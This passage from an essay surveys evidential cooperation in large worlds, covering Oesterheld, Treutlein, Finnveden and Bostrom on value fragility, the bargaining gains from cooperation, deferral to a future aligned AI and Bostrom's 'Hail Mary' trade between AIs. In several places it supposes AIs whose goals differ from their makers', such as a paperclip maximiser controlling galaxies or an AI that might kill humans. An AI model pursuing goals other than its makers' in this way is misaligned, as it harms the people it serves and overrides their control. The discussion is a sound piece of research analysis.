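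Oesterheld accepts that human values are fragile, but thinks they are less fragile than Yudkowsky says. A world of endlessly repeated happiness may be boring, but he thinks it is much better than one full of suffering and cruelty. So even if we miss significant parts of what other cooperators value, taking the rest into account could make a big difference to them. He admits that this judgement may reflect his own values, which are mostly about welfare, especially preventing suffering.

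His reply is more convincing for small changes than for large ones. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that rebuilds everything it can reach around one set of goals, so whatever the goals omit disappears. Someone who ends a famine leaves people's friendships and discoveries alone, so they don't need a theory of why those things matter. A civilisation that redesigned its whole region for the sake of strangers would need such a theory.

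Yudkowsky was also writing about a different problem, how to make an AI care about human values. An AI could know exactly what we want and be indifferent to it, whereas cooperators already have a reason to help and only lack knowledge of what others want. Oesterheld also points out that a cooperator only has to benefit many other cooperators, no matter which ones, while the makers of an AI want it to have the values of one particular species or group.

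### Two maps of value space

How much this helps depends on how values are distributed. Oesterheld draws two hypothetical maps, on which each point is a possible value system and similar systems lie close together. He stresses that neither map has any factual basis.

The values that significant numbers of agents hold might form small clusters, separated by goals that hardly anyone has, such as making as many paperclips as possible. If values are fragile, a helper who aims at a cluster and just misses it benefits nobody. Alternatively, the values that agents hold might fill one compact region, more densely in some places than in others. A helper who misses there still benefits someone other than the intended recipient.

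Suppose value systems differ in twenty yes-or-no features, and a helper has a 90 per cent chance of guessing each one correctly. The chance of getting all twenty right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Suppose also that a single error makes the help worthless to the intended recipient. On the clustered map, the chance q that help matches what somebody wants is then 0.12. With the decision correlation of 0.6 used earlier, cooperating is worthwhile only if the benefit is at least about 14 times the cost. If agents hold every combination of the twenty features, q is 1 and the benefit has to be only 5/3 of the cost. This holds even if few agents hold any one combination, as long as other helpers' errors reach each combination roughly in proportion to the number of agents who hold it.

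Oesterheld guesses that religions, nations and political camps form clusters of moral views on each planet. Many people accept most of the Quran's moral views and many accept most of the Bible's, but few accept a mixture. He thinks these clusters are partly accidental. In another history, the Bible might have included a command to fast during Ramadan. A large enough universe would contain all such variations, and he expects them to be about as common as the two religions we know.

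This is a good reason to think that the gaps between human moralities are filled. But it doesn't show that human moralities are close to those of other species, since all the variations on human history could form a single isolated cluster. A large enough universe also contains a few agents with almost every set of values, including some who want paperclips. We therefore need to know how many agents hold each set of values, which we can't infer from the size of the universe.

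The maps also leave out the possibility that a nearly correct guess can do harm. If we correctly guess that a civilisation values respect for authority, and so strengthen the authorities on our own planet, we may strengthen exactly the kind it would oppose. Oesterheld quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene, who observes that American social conservatives respect the authorities their own group recognises but have little respect for the United Nations.

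### What broad knowledge is good for

For now, Oesterheld recommends giving more weight to universalist values, meaning those that a large share of superrational reasoners hold. One way is to encourage people to care about a wider range of others. Many people favour their own country because they grew up there, which gives no one on another planet a reason to favour it, though an outsider could prefer a country for impartial reasons, such as its tolerance of homosexuality. He thinks the same applies to favouring one's own race or species, or minds made of the same material.

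Oesterheld would also promote care and fairness ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals tend to favour this ranking, so we should be suspicious of it, especially as many civilisations could want people everywhere to be loyal to their friends. He accepts that universalist values can refer to local ones, as when people want to preserve other people's cultural heritage, but he thinks this wish is usually weak, because few would defend human sacrifice as a tradition.

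Avoiding outcomes that almost everyone rejects takes less knowledge than finding the ones they like best. On the clustered map, a helper could know that a planet covered in paperclips belongs to none of the clusters without knowing where the clusters are. Fragility makes this kind of help more valuable, because if a good outcome has many indispensable components, a helper who recognises only a few of them can still prevent some disasters. But a species can avoid its own pain without minding a stranger's, so predicting that distant cooperators would reject a world full of suffering still requires an assumption about their values.

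We can also moderate extremes, as Oesterheld suggests utilitarians should do by giving some weight to goals other than welfare. Suppose a society devotes all its resources to one goal, and returns diminish so that what it achieves on each goal grows with the square root of the resources devoted to it. Moving 1 per cent of its resources to a neglected goal reduces what it achieves on the first by 0.5 per cent, but achieves 10 per cent as much on the neglected goal as devoting everything to it would. The move is worthwhile if the neglected goal's expected weight in the compromise is more than about a twentieth of the first goal's. However, we can't tell from this calculation which neglected goal to choose.

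None of these policies helps agents who care only about their own surroundings. Love of one's own children may be among the most common values in the universe, but we can't do anything for a distant parent who doesn't care about other people's children. So we can't infer how useful a value is for cooperation from how common it is. But few views are as narrow as that of the Namuhs. Oesterheld notes that if a species cares only about beings that are conscious, have language or can recognise themselves in a mirror, humans may well qualify.

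### Acting on one observation

Suppose we have seen a trait in one civilisation, our own, and have to decide whether to act as if other cooperators have it too. Let s be the share of cooperators who have the trait. As before, if we considered every value of s equally likely before observing our own case, s now has a probability density of 2s and a mean of 2/3.

Consider an action that is worth +1 to each cooperator with the trait and −1 to each of the rest, such as promoting a custom that some would welcome and others would hate. Its value per cooperator is s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1, so its expected value is

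2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3.

It does net harm if s is below 1/2, and the chance of that is (1/2)², or 25 per cent.

Now suppose the action is still worth +1 to those with the trait, but only −0.1 to the others, who find it slightly wasteful. Its value is then 1.1s − 0.1, which averages about 0.63. It does net harm only if s is below 1/11, which has a probability of 1/121, or about 0.8 per cent.

Choosing an action that bothers the others less has therefore reduced the risk from 25 per cent to under 1 per cent, with no new evidence. To make the original action equally safe, we would have to sample five more civilisations at random and observe the trait in all five.

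The example assumes that all cooperators have equal weights and that we can measure their gains and losses on a common scale. It also assumes that our civilisation is a random draw from those that contain cooperators, and that nobody picked the trait because humans have it. The last assumption is usually false. The choice of prior is also open to dispute, so the table repeats the calculation for two other priors from the discussion of the N = 1 problem. The last row assumes that there are ten rival customs, that each society has exactly one, and that every way of dividing societies among the ten is equally likely beforehand.

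| Belief before the observation | Average share afterwards | Worth +1 or −1 | Worth +1 or −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every share equally likely | 0.67 | Expected value 0.33, 25% chance of harm | Expected value 0.63, 0.8% chance of harm |
| Every tenfold range from one in a million to one equally likely | 0.50 | Expected value 0, 50% chance of harm | Expected value 0.45, 9% chance of harm |
| One of ten rival customs | 0.18 | Expected value −0.64, 99% chance of harm | Expected value 0.10, 23% chance of harm |

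Nobody can show which row is right, and people would also disagree about how to weight the rows in an average. Some philosophers think that with evidence this thin, we should hold a range of reasonable probabilities instead of a single exact one. A cautious person who accepts this might act only when the expected value is positive across the whole range. If the range consists of these three rows, she would reject the action worth +1 or −1 and accept the milder one.

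Her decision then depends on what she counts as reasonable. If she also considers a hundred rival customs, the average share after one observation is 2/101, and even the milder action has a negative expected value. Detailed customs probably belong in a row like that, while a general concern for fairness may belong nearer the top. The −0.1 is also a guess, because we don't know what cooperators without the trait would want us to do with the resources.

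### Rules of thumb

No human could calculate the full compromise utility function before each decision. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, which calls itself highly speculative, proposes simple rules that approximate it. One is to benefit other cooperators' values considerably when this requires little sacrifice, and not to harm them for small gains. The rule is easy to follow and unlikely to go badly wrong, but it is vague and captures only part of the possible gains from cooperation.

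The post describes two ways of doing better. Cooperators can work on projects that several value systems favour, or they can use a special advantage, such as a skill or position that lets them help a value system few others can help. According to the post, special advantages may produce particularly large gains, but shared projects are harder to get wrong because they usually benefit the helper's own values too.

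People risk choosing rules that suit themselves. In the post, "superrationalizing" means believing that you follow one rule when a different one guides you. The post illustrates this with two invented groups, Straightforwardists, whose priorities are popular with most cooperators, and Complicatedists, whose priorities are rare and hard to understand. A Straightforwardist might decide that everyone should keep things simple and work on popular projects. A Complicatedist, afraid of being overlooked, might devote himself to helping the even more obscure Supercomplicatedists, hoping that others will take equal care over minorities.

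Both make the same mistake. Other agents' choices correlate with the reasoning that actually produces one's own. If the Straightforwardist keeps things simple because simplicity benefits her, the corresponding choice for a Complicatedist is whatever benefits him. She has then given up resources for a compromise without getting the help she expected in return.

People can also be too trusting. Suppose a Complicatedist works full time on the majority's favourite project, confident that someone better placed will look after his own values. If even he never looks for chances to help obscure value systems, he has little reason to expect that anyone else will.

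To guard against this, CLR outlines a practical procedure. It starts with the value systems found on Earth, weighted by how many of their supporters take ECL seriously and how much influence those supporters have. It then makes these weights more equal, since some value systems may be common here only by historical accident. Cooperators use chance to decide which unfamiliar value systems to study, so that rare ones get some attention. They adjust their projects to do less damage to others, and give extra weight to any value system that loses out as a result. They could also set aside time each month to think about how to help one value system picked at random. CLR says it isn't obvious that this would still produce gains, given people's errors and biases.

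The procedure doesn't require knowledge of extraterrestrials. CLR argues that little is lost by leaving their values out of the compromise, because adding more value systems also divides each helper's attention further. If we help the value systems we know, civilisations with alien values will probably help the ones they know, and everyone will be working with good information.

However, we benefit only if somebody elsewhere knows our values. People who care about art can expect help from planets where some inhabitants also care about art. If a value exists only among humans and very similar species, help for it can come only from them. The procedure avoids having to predict alien values by limiting cooperation to civilisations whose values overlap with ours, so our gain still depends on how common our values are.

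### When the other side may be rare

Treutlein models this kind of uncertainty as a bargaining problem. Each player lives in a separate universe and has a type, which covers both its values and its circumstances. A player knows its own type but has only probabilities for everyone else's. In a simplified form, a player of type t can expect

own contribution + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t),

where n is the number of players, p(t′ | t) is the probability it gives to another player's being of type t′, and u(t′, t) is the benefit that a player of type t′ produces for type t. When n is very large, the player's own contribution is negligible. What matters is what it believes about the others.

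In his examples there are two types, equally common overall, but each player thinks that others are more likely to share its own type. Let q now be the probability that a given player has the other type. If returns grow with the square root of resources, the gain from trade, as a proportion of what each side could achieve alone, works out as

√(1 + (q / (1 − q))²) − 1.

Treutlein also considers logarithmic returns, which diminish faster. The figures below follow from his formulas, with a billion units of resources in the logarithmic case.

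| Probability that another player has the other type | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 9% |

With square-root returns, lowering the probability from 1/2 to 1/4 removes almost nine-tenths of the gain. This is more than the three-quarters implied by the rule of thumb that the gain falls with the square of the probability, which works well only when the probability is low. With logarithmic returns, the same change removes only about two-thirds of the gain, so knowing how quickly other agents' returns diminish can matter as much as knowing how common those agents are.

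The same applies to doubts about whether others reason as we do. Treutlein shows that an agent can allow for these doubts by giving less weight to types that are less likely to cooperate. If only one in a thousand agents of every type cooperates, this makes no difference in a large enough universe, because expected gains and losses shrink together. But if two types are equally common and each thinks its own agents are twice as likely to cooperate as the other's, the other type's effective probability drops from 1/2 to 1/3. With square-root returns, the gain from cooperation then falls from 41 to 12 per cent.

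The model leaves out much of the difficulty. A player may not know how many art lovers there are, but it knows exactly what an art lover wants and how to provide it. We could represent doubts about this by adding a type for every possible version of art lover, but Treutlein warns that if there are as many types as players, we can no longer assume that a player's own contribution is negligible. He also assumes players can commit once and for all, and he doesn't model uncertainty about which compromise the others will choose.

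Above all, the players start from a common prior, so they disagree only because each has private information about itself. Treutlein says that dropping this assumption could reduce the gains further or make the analysis fail completely. Real civilisations might well start from different priors. Two people on Earth can look at the same observation and estimate the average share of a trait at 0.67 and 0.18, so there is no obvious reason to expect people on different planets to agree.

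### Helping a random civilisation

Some actions may benefit distant civilisations whatever they value. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden asks how much more we should care about such actions if we accept ECL. His examples concern AI that doesn't share its makers' values. If people can't prevent such an AI, they might at least keep it from becoming spiteful or unwilling to compromise, which could benefit any civilisation it later deals with.

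In his model, we can benefit either our own values by x units or a randomly chosen civilisation's values by 1 unit. Let f be the average overlap between our values and another civilisation's, where 0 means we don't care at all about what it wants and 1 means we care about that as much as what we want ourselves. Without ECL, we should help the random civilisation if f is greater than x.

With ECL, our choice is also evidence that others will make the corresponding choice. Let a be our average influence, in this evidential sense, on civilisations weighted by how much they share our values, and let b be the average weighted by how much they don't. Finnveden finds that we should then help the random civilisation if

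f + (1 − f) × b/a

is greater than x. Dividing this by f gives the factor by which ECL raises the importance of helping others:

1 + ((1 − f) / f) × (b / a).

To guess f, Finnveden gives himself a one-third chance of ending up with simple values, such as a form of hedonism, that a third of evolved civilisations would share. Otherwise he expects to have complex values and to care about benefits to other civilisations 10 per cent as much as benefits to his own. This puts f at about 18 per cent. He also guesses that b is a third of a, which raises the value of helping a random civilisation from about 18 to about 45 per cent of the value of helping ourselves, a factor of about 2.5. He calls these numbers wild guesses and suspects that more thought would lead him to a factor between 1.5 and 10.

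He leaves out civilisations that care only about local matters. They have no reason to take part in ECL, so our choices are no evidence about theirs, and their number doesn't affect the factor. He also leaves out AIs that don't share their makers' values, and estimates that including these AIs would at most double the importance of helping others.

The result depends heavily on b/a, the subject of DiGiovanni's objection. If agents correlate only with those who share their values, b is zero, the factor is 1 and ECL adds nothing. If b is a tenth of a, the factor is about 1.5. The factor is much larger for someone whose values overlap very little with those of other civilisations. If f is 1 per cent and b is still a third of a, the factor is 34, although helping a random civilisation then counts for only 34 per cent as much as helping oneself.

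Finnveden estimates f by averaging over the values one might end up with, which he notes is a controversial way to handle moral uncertainty. He also assumes that other civilisations face a choice similar enough to ours, an assumption he describes as a bit shaky.

The model assumes that we know how to produce a unit of benefit for a civilisation picked at random. This is plausible for preventing spite, since a spiteful AI wants to frustrate others whatever they value. It is less plausible for building something that they would all enjoy. If an intended benefit suits only a fraction m of civilisations and does nothing for the rest, its value to us is multiplied by m. With Finnveden's guesses, a project that suits one civilisation in ten therefore counts for 4.5 per cent as much as helping ourselves, instead of 45 per cent.

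## The case for leaving the detail to a future aligned AI

People who find these estimates too rough to use can still act on ECL. Oesterheld argues that some ways of helping distant cooperators require no knowledge of their values, as long as somebody will have that knowledge later. For example, people can research what the compromise utility function contains, persuade others to take part, or try to ensure that future AI systems cooperate superrationally.

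The argument for deferral has four premises:

1. People today know too little about distant civilisations to promote their values in any detail.
2. Later reasoners, in particular an aligned AI, will know much more.
3. Later reasoners will control most of the resources that Earth's civilisation ever uses.
4. People today can affect whether those reasoners cooperate, and how well.

If all this is true, people today should concentrate on making later reasoners able and willing to cooperate, and leave them to work out what distant civilisations want. Oesterheld thinks that getting future AIs to reason correctly about decision theory may be the most important of his practical recommendations. The premise about resources is close to Finnveden's point in *Implications of ECL* that later actors will have to decide what to do with the universe, while people today can concentrate on handing it over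 to a competent civilisation.

Our successors' greater resources matter more than their greater knowledge. Suppose we have one unit of resources for helping distant civilisations, and a one-in-ten chance that our help suits the recipients. Our successors, if they cooperate, will have a million units and an even chance of getting it right. Helping now is worth 0.1. If spending the unit on our successors instead raises the chance that they cooperate by one in ten thousand, that is worth 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 50, or 500 times as much. It is still worth 100 times as much if they know no more than we do. But the spending is worth nothing if it doesn't change what they do, and it does harm if it makes them even slightly less likely to cooperate.

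### More intelligence or more data

We know little about the details, though we can already act on some broad concerns. Later reasoners may know much more if we already have the evidence but can't work out what follows from it. Greater intelligence will help less if we lack the evidence.

A future aligned AI could help a great deal by reading every ethnography, testing thousands of evolutionary explanations against each other, and finding out which human values depend on which features of human life. It could also let artificial creatures evolve in simulated worlds. But a simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions, and its designers have to check those against the one history of life they know.

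Suppose an AI has a theory of social evolution with one unknown setting. At the high setting, 80 per cent of civilisations care about strangers, and at the low setting 20 per cent do. The AI starts out considering the two settings equally likely. Humans care about strangers, and taking this into account makes the high setting four times as likely as the low one (ignoring any selection effect). The AI then simulates a million planets at each setting. About 800,000 civilisations care about strangers at the high setting and about 200,000 at the low one. The theory already implied these results, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. If the AI instead found three real civilisations, picked at random, and all three cared about strangers, the odds would rise to 256 to 1.

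An AI could avoid relying on Earth as its only example if it could calculate a planet's history directly from the laws of physics, which scientists can test without visiting other biospheres. But nobody knows whether any computer could follow the chemistry of a whole planet for billions of years. A less detailed model would need simplifications, which the AI could check only against Earth.

The AI could also search for other civilisations, but there may be none within reach. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers it far from certain, and arguably not even likely, that the observable universe contains any. Any the AI found would probably be those that had spread furthest, because they are the easiest to notice. This bias may be tolerable for ECL, since expanding civilisations may have most of the influence.

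Intelligence should help more with working out how AIs' values come to differ from their makers'. This depends partly on mathematics and engineering, which researchers can study on Earth. Bostrom raises the possibility that, in every civilisation, nearly all failed attempts to align an AI go wrong in the same direction. An AI could investigate this by building many small systems in different ways, although it could try only the methods that it or its makers had thought of.

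So a future aligned AI may learn which values go with which ways of life and still not know how common each way of life is. It would at least have plenty of time. Bostrom points out that a century more or less is negligible on an astronomical timescale.

### Will later reasoners have the means and the will?

Humans are currently, in Bostrom's words, "mostly powerless outside the thin crust of a single planet". If their successors spread through space, they will have nearly all the resources. If civilisation ends first, deferral achieves nothing, and Earth will have given only the help that people provided beforehand. This possibility alone does not defeat the argument, because with the numbers above, deferral would still be worth five times as much as helping now even if civilisation had only a 1 per cent chance of surviving.

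The weakest premise is that people can get later reasoners to cooperate well. DiGiovanni doubts that even advanced superintelligences could use ECL to guide their actions. The premise also requires an aligned AI, and alignment is unsolved. Finnveden notes that AI is progressing fast, and is not fully confident that humanity will create and empower only aligned systems. If alignment fails, deferral could give a system with other goals most of what Earth's civilisation will ever have.

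### Two ways to build a cooperating AI

In one design Oesterheld considers, the makers give the AI the compromise utility function as its goal. Nobody can write this function down, but the makers might be able to write an instruction to find the superrational cooperators in the AI's model of the world, work out what they want for distant places, and add up those preferences. Oesterheld thinks this would be about as hard as telling an AI to find humans and combine their goals. It might even be easier, because a definition of a superrational cooperator could be shorter than a definition of a human.

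In the other design, the makers give the AI their own values and a sound decision theory, and let it discover that cooperation serves those values.

Oesterheld considers the self-discovering AI safer because it can correct its makers' mistakes. If the argument for ECL is wrong, an AI with the compromise as its goal will keep serving extraterrestrials and get nothing in return. The self-discovering AI cooperates only because it expects to gain, so it will stop if it learns that there are no extraterrestrials. It can also replace its makers' account of the compromise with a better one.

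Invented numbers can illustrate the value of this protection. Suppose an AI that pursues only its makers' values achieves 100 by their standards. If ECL is sound, an AI that cooperates achieves 120. If ECL is unsound, an AI with the compromise as its goal achieves only 10. An AI left to discover cooperation for itself would still achieve 100 if it never did so. In that case, makers should choose the compromise as the goal only if they are more than 82 per cent sure that ECL is sound. They would need to be surer still if the AI had some chance of discovering cooperation.

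The calculation assumes that the self-discovering AI never mistakenly concludes that it should cooperate. Its makers also have to give it the right decision theory, which they may not be able to specify directly. Oesterheld expects that an AI's decision theory could result from many separate choices about its architecture, so researchers would first have to learn what those choices imply. The AI must also be able to infer that unobservable civilisations exist and care what happens to them. Oesterheld thinks both are harder to influence than its decision theory.

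### Following the lead of other AIs

Both designs fail if the makers cannot give an AI the values they intend. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) proposes a fallback in which the makers give their AI the goal of following the lead of AIs elsewhere in the multiverse, and hope that some of those AIs are friendly to humans.

In the original version, the AI copies what it believes other AIs build. To tell whether a copy is close enough, it needs a human sense of similarity, by which a large person is more like a small person than like a cylinder of the same size and mass. Another version avoids this problem by having the AI work out what instructions a distant AI would give if it saw a message describing our situation, and then follow them. The distant AI knows its own values, so nobody on Earth has to describe them. The makers of the AI on Earth no longer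 need to predict what distant minds want, but their AI still does, because nobody ever sends the message and it has to predict the reply.

Bostrom's newest version uses trade. The makers give their AI an extra wish that distant AIs can satisfy with very few resources, such as that each create a certain one-megabyte file, which he calls a cookie. Distant AIs that foresee this wish make the file, and in return the AI on Earth uses some of its resources as they would like. Oesterheld distinguishes this kind of trade from superrationality because trading partners need models of each other, while superrational cooperators only need to reason alike. He thinks superrationality is much easier to apply.

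Bostrom suggests multiplying the AI's success at its main goal, U₁, by a factor that depends on U₂, the share of distant AIs that make the file. Leaving out a very small extra term, the AI maximises

U = U₁ × (1 + 0.1 × U₂).

Suppose the AI's main goal has gone wrong and it wants only paperclips, and that it controls 100 billion galaxies. Persuading 1 per cent of distant AIs to make the file raises U by one part in a thousand (0.1 × 0.01), so the AI would give up to 100 million galaxies for it. (Bostrom says a billion, which seems to be a slip.) Suppose the distant AIs capture only 1 per cent of this, only 1 per cent of them have any human-friendly values, and those values have only 1 per cent of the decision power within those AIs. Humans would still get 100 galaxies. Bostrom thinks people would be happy with a small share, since most would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a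 1 per cent chance of a hundred.

Bostrom's result depends on how many distant AIs are friendly to humans, and his figure of 1 per cent is only an illustration. He considers limiting trade to civilisations like our own by using the human genome as the file. The idea is that only AIs built by something very like humans could make it. In a small universe, probably nobody else would have our genome. In a large enough one, some AI would want almost any genome, so distant AIs could make one at random and still expect to find a trading partner.

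### Cosmic norms

In his 2024 draft, Bostrom suggests that an AI should defer to others even if its makers succeed in giving it their own values. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more powerful beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They could be advanced civilisations, AIs, gods, or whoever is running our world as a simulation. If the host has norms, people may have moral and self-interested reasons to build an AI that respects them. People mostly do not know what these norms require, but a superintelligent AI would be better at working that out.

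Bostrom's "good cosmic citizen" would defer more than ECL requires. Under ECL, an AI promotes other values because its choice is evidence that others will promote its own. A good cosmic citizen would also accept less influence than its makers considered fair. The cosmic host's norms might give each civilisation one vote, or give more votes to those that arrived earlier or use more energy, and Bostrom thinks we should not insist on the scheme we prefer. Building this deference into an AI is risky on present evidence. He allows that the host's members could be uncoordinated or in conflict, in which case there might be few norms to follow, and an AI that misjudged the norms could give up its makers' interests for nothing.

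He adds that the host might be content for humans to leave most decisions to a better-informed stage of civilisation, but only if that stage will want to follow the norms. If the reasons for following the norms are self-interested, better-informed successors should be more likely to recognise those reasons. If the reasons are moral, the successors must also have the right motives, so people now would have to care about what kind of successors they create.

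### The choices that come first

An AI's makers cannot leave its values for it to work out, even if it is certain to cooperate and adopt the compromise. Oesterheld argues that the compromise is made from the cooperators' original goals. Suppose there are m equally powerful civilisations, each with one AI. Without cooperation, each civilisation determines the goals of its own AI. With cooperation, it determines 1/m of a compromise that all m AIs pursue, so it has the same influence. If every civilisation gave its AI the goal of making paperclips and relied on the compromise to correct this, the compromise would also be to make paperclips.

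Oesterheld is not completely sure of this, because such AIs might recognise that other value systems originally held all the power and give those values some weight. But he considers this an intuition rather than an argument, and does not think it should affect anyone's priorities.

An AI that faithfully pursues human values could also disappoint distant cooperators. Oesterheld imagines a civilisation of happy, law-abiding, art-loving extraterrestrials who enslave or kill trillions of less intelligent creatures every year. He suspects that humans who care about distant beings at all would also care about these victims, and would think much less of the civilisation for harming them. Many distant cooperators might judge our treatment of animals the same way, in which case the values the AI's makers choose for it would affect those cooperators too.

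The decision theory an AI starts with may also limit what it can conclude later. Suppose a causal decision theorist hears one evening that someone will copy her overnight and make all the copies play the donation game in the morning. She should commit herself to cooperating before she goes to bed, because this will cause her copies to cooperate. But she has no such reason to cooperate with a distant civilisation, since its similarity to her doesn't result from anything she will do. She could become far more intelligent and still see no reason to take part in ECL. (The many-worlds interpretation would provide a partial exception, because new near-copies of her would keep branching off.)

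An AI's makers could put it in her position without noticing. Many philosophers accept causal decision theory, and if they are right, this would not be a mistake. To make ECL possible, the makers must either take a side in this dispute or build an AI that can reconsider how it makes decisions.

### The danger of learning too early

Even an AI with suitable values and a suitable decision theory can lose its reason to cooperate by learning things in the wrong order. Oesterheld illustrates this with a remote-controlled cake maker. One of two agents likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the other likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Tomorrow, each will get two buttons for a distant machine that makes only one flavour, but neither knows which. One button sends some cake to the agent who presses it, and the other sends 20 per cent more to the other agent. Each can press only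 one button, they cannot communicate, and their decisions about cooperation are perfectly correlated.

On the first day their situations are symmetrical, so the natural compromise is to maximise the sum of their utilities, which means giving all the cake to whoever likes its flavour more. If the machine makes vanilla, the vanilla lover keeps one unit and receives another 1.2. Each unit is worth 2 to him, so he gets 4.4 and the strawberry lover gets nothing. If the machine makes strawberry, the results are reversed. With even odds, each can expect 2.2 from this compromise, compared with 1.5 if they each kept their own cake.

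On the second day they learn that the machine makes vanilla. The strawberry lover now gets 0 if they keep to the compromise and 1 if both abandon it, so she has a reason to abandon it. They could still adopt a different compromise that gives her utility twice the weight of his. Each would then send cake to the other, and both would be slightly better off than if each kept their own cake.

| Policy | Strawberry lover, if the cake is vanilla | Vanilla lover, if the cake is vanilla | Expected value for each on day one |
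|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps their own cake | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Compromise chosen on day one | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Compromise chosen on day two | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

They lose more than half of the expected gain from cooperation by learning the flavour before committing. They would lose all of it if the second button sent no extra cake. The first-day compromise would still be worth 2 to each on average, but once they knew the flavour, neither could gain without the other losing.

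Oesterheld concludes that both should commit themselves on the first day. More generally, he favours updateless decision theories, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it received the news. He doubts that the weights in ECL's compromise would shift much in practice, because only broad and reliable knowledge of the whole multiverse would shift them. But people who favour deferral hope an AI will acquire this kind of knowledge. An AI that learned enough about how common its values were, or about which values its region was best suited to promote, could end up in the same position as the strawberry lover on the second day.

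Learning what art lovers enjoy makes an AI better able to help them, but learning how many there are, whether they cooperate, or which side gains more may remove its own reason to help. Ideally, it would commit itself before investigating these questions. People face a smaller version of the same risk. Oesterheld warns that even researching whether a compromise benefits you can be harmful if you have not committed yourself first.

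Early commitments can also go wrong. Finnveden worries about commitment races, in which each party hurries to bind itself to improve its bargaining position and risks leaving everyone worse off. He suggests it may be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until they and we are more competent. But they would then also have to delay making commitments and avoid learning the wrong things in the meantime. An AI could instead commit to a procedure, such as promoting whatever compromise everyone would have accepted before knowing their own position. This leaves the details open, but someone still has to decide how much the parties are assumed to have known.

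### What Finnveden would do now

Finnveden is inclined to leave most questions about what humanity should eventually do to the future, and asks what might be worth doing sooner. He calls his answers speculative. Some concern the later reasoners themselves:

- People can help humanity become a healthy and philosophically competent civilisation, which was already important without ECL.
- They can learn enough about ECL to reduce the risk of unwise commitments and of learning too much too soon.
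- They can try to influence AIs that do not share their makers' values. Such an AI might treat humans better if it accepted ECL, for instance by leaving them a solar system instead of killing them, and it might also trade with distant civilisations instead of fighting them. Finnveden warns that it is hard to tell which changes would help.

His other suggestions would change people's own priorities. One is to worry slightly less about human extinction from causes other than AI, because extraterrestrials might use some of the space that humans left empty. He estimates that only about a third of the space humans could reach first would otherwise stay empty, and that the chance of intelligence not evolving again on Earth is perhaps one in three. On these estimates, only about a tenth of the space would go unused. If we cared about extraterrestrials' values as much as our own, preventing such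 an extinction could be up to ten times less important. But he would be surprised if ECL implied that we should care even half as much about their values as about ours, and he doubts that the effect would halve the importance of preventing extinction.

He also thinks ECL might favour reducing suffering. Many more civilisations may share a person's dislike of suffering than share their detailed picture of a good future. If ten times as many agents share the dislike, but their decisions correlate with that person's half as strongly on average, reducing suffering becomes five times as valuable relative to creating that future. This argument already depends on how common a value is, a question that deferral was meant to leave until later, and one example of evolved life cannot support a figure like ten.

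Cooperating with the values of other humans takes less guesswork. Finnveden's main example is people who want to create as much good as possible in the long-term future and people who mainly want to prevent suffering in it. He thinks they should take good opportunities to help each other, and avoid actions that slightly advance their own side's goals but greatly harm the other's. Members of each group can say what they want, and we know that at least one evolved species can hold both sets of values. Some people on each side have also thought about ECL in similar ways, which makes it more plausible that their decisions are correlated. Finnveden guesses that his decisions are at least 10 per cent as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his, so he should care at least 10 per cent as much about those different values as about his own.
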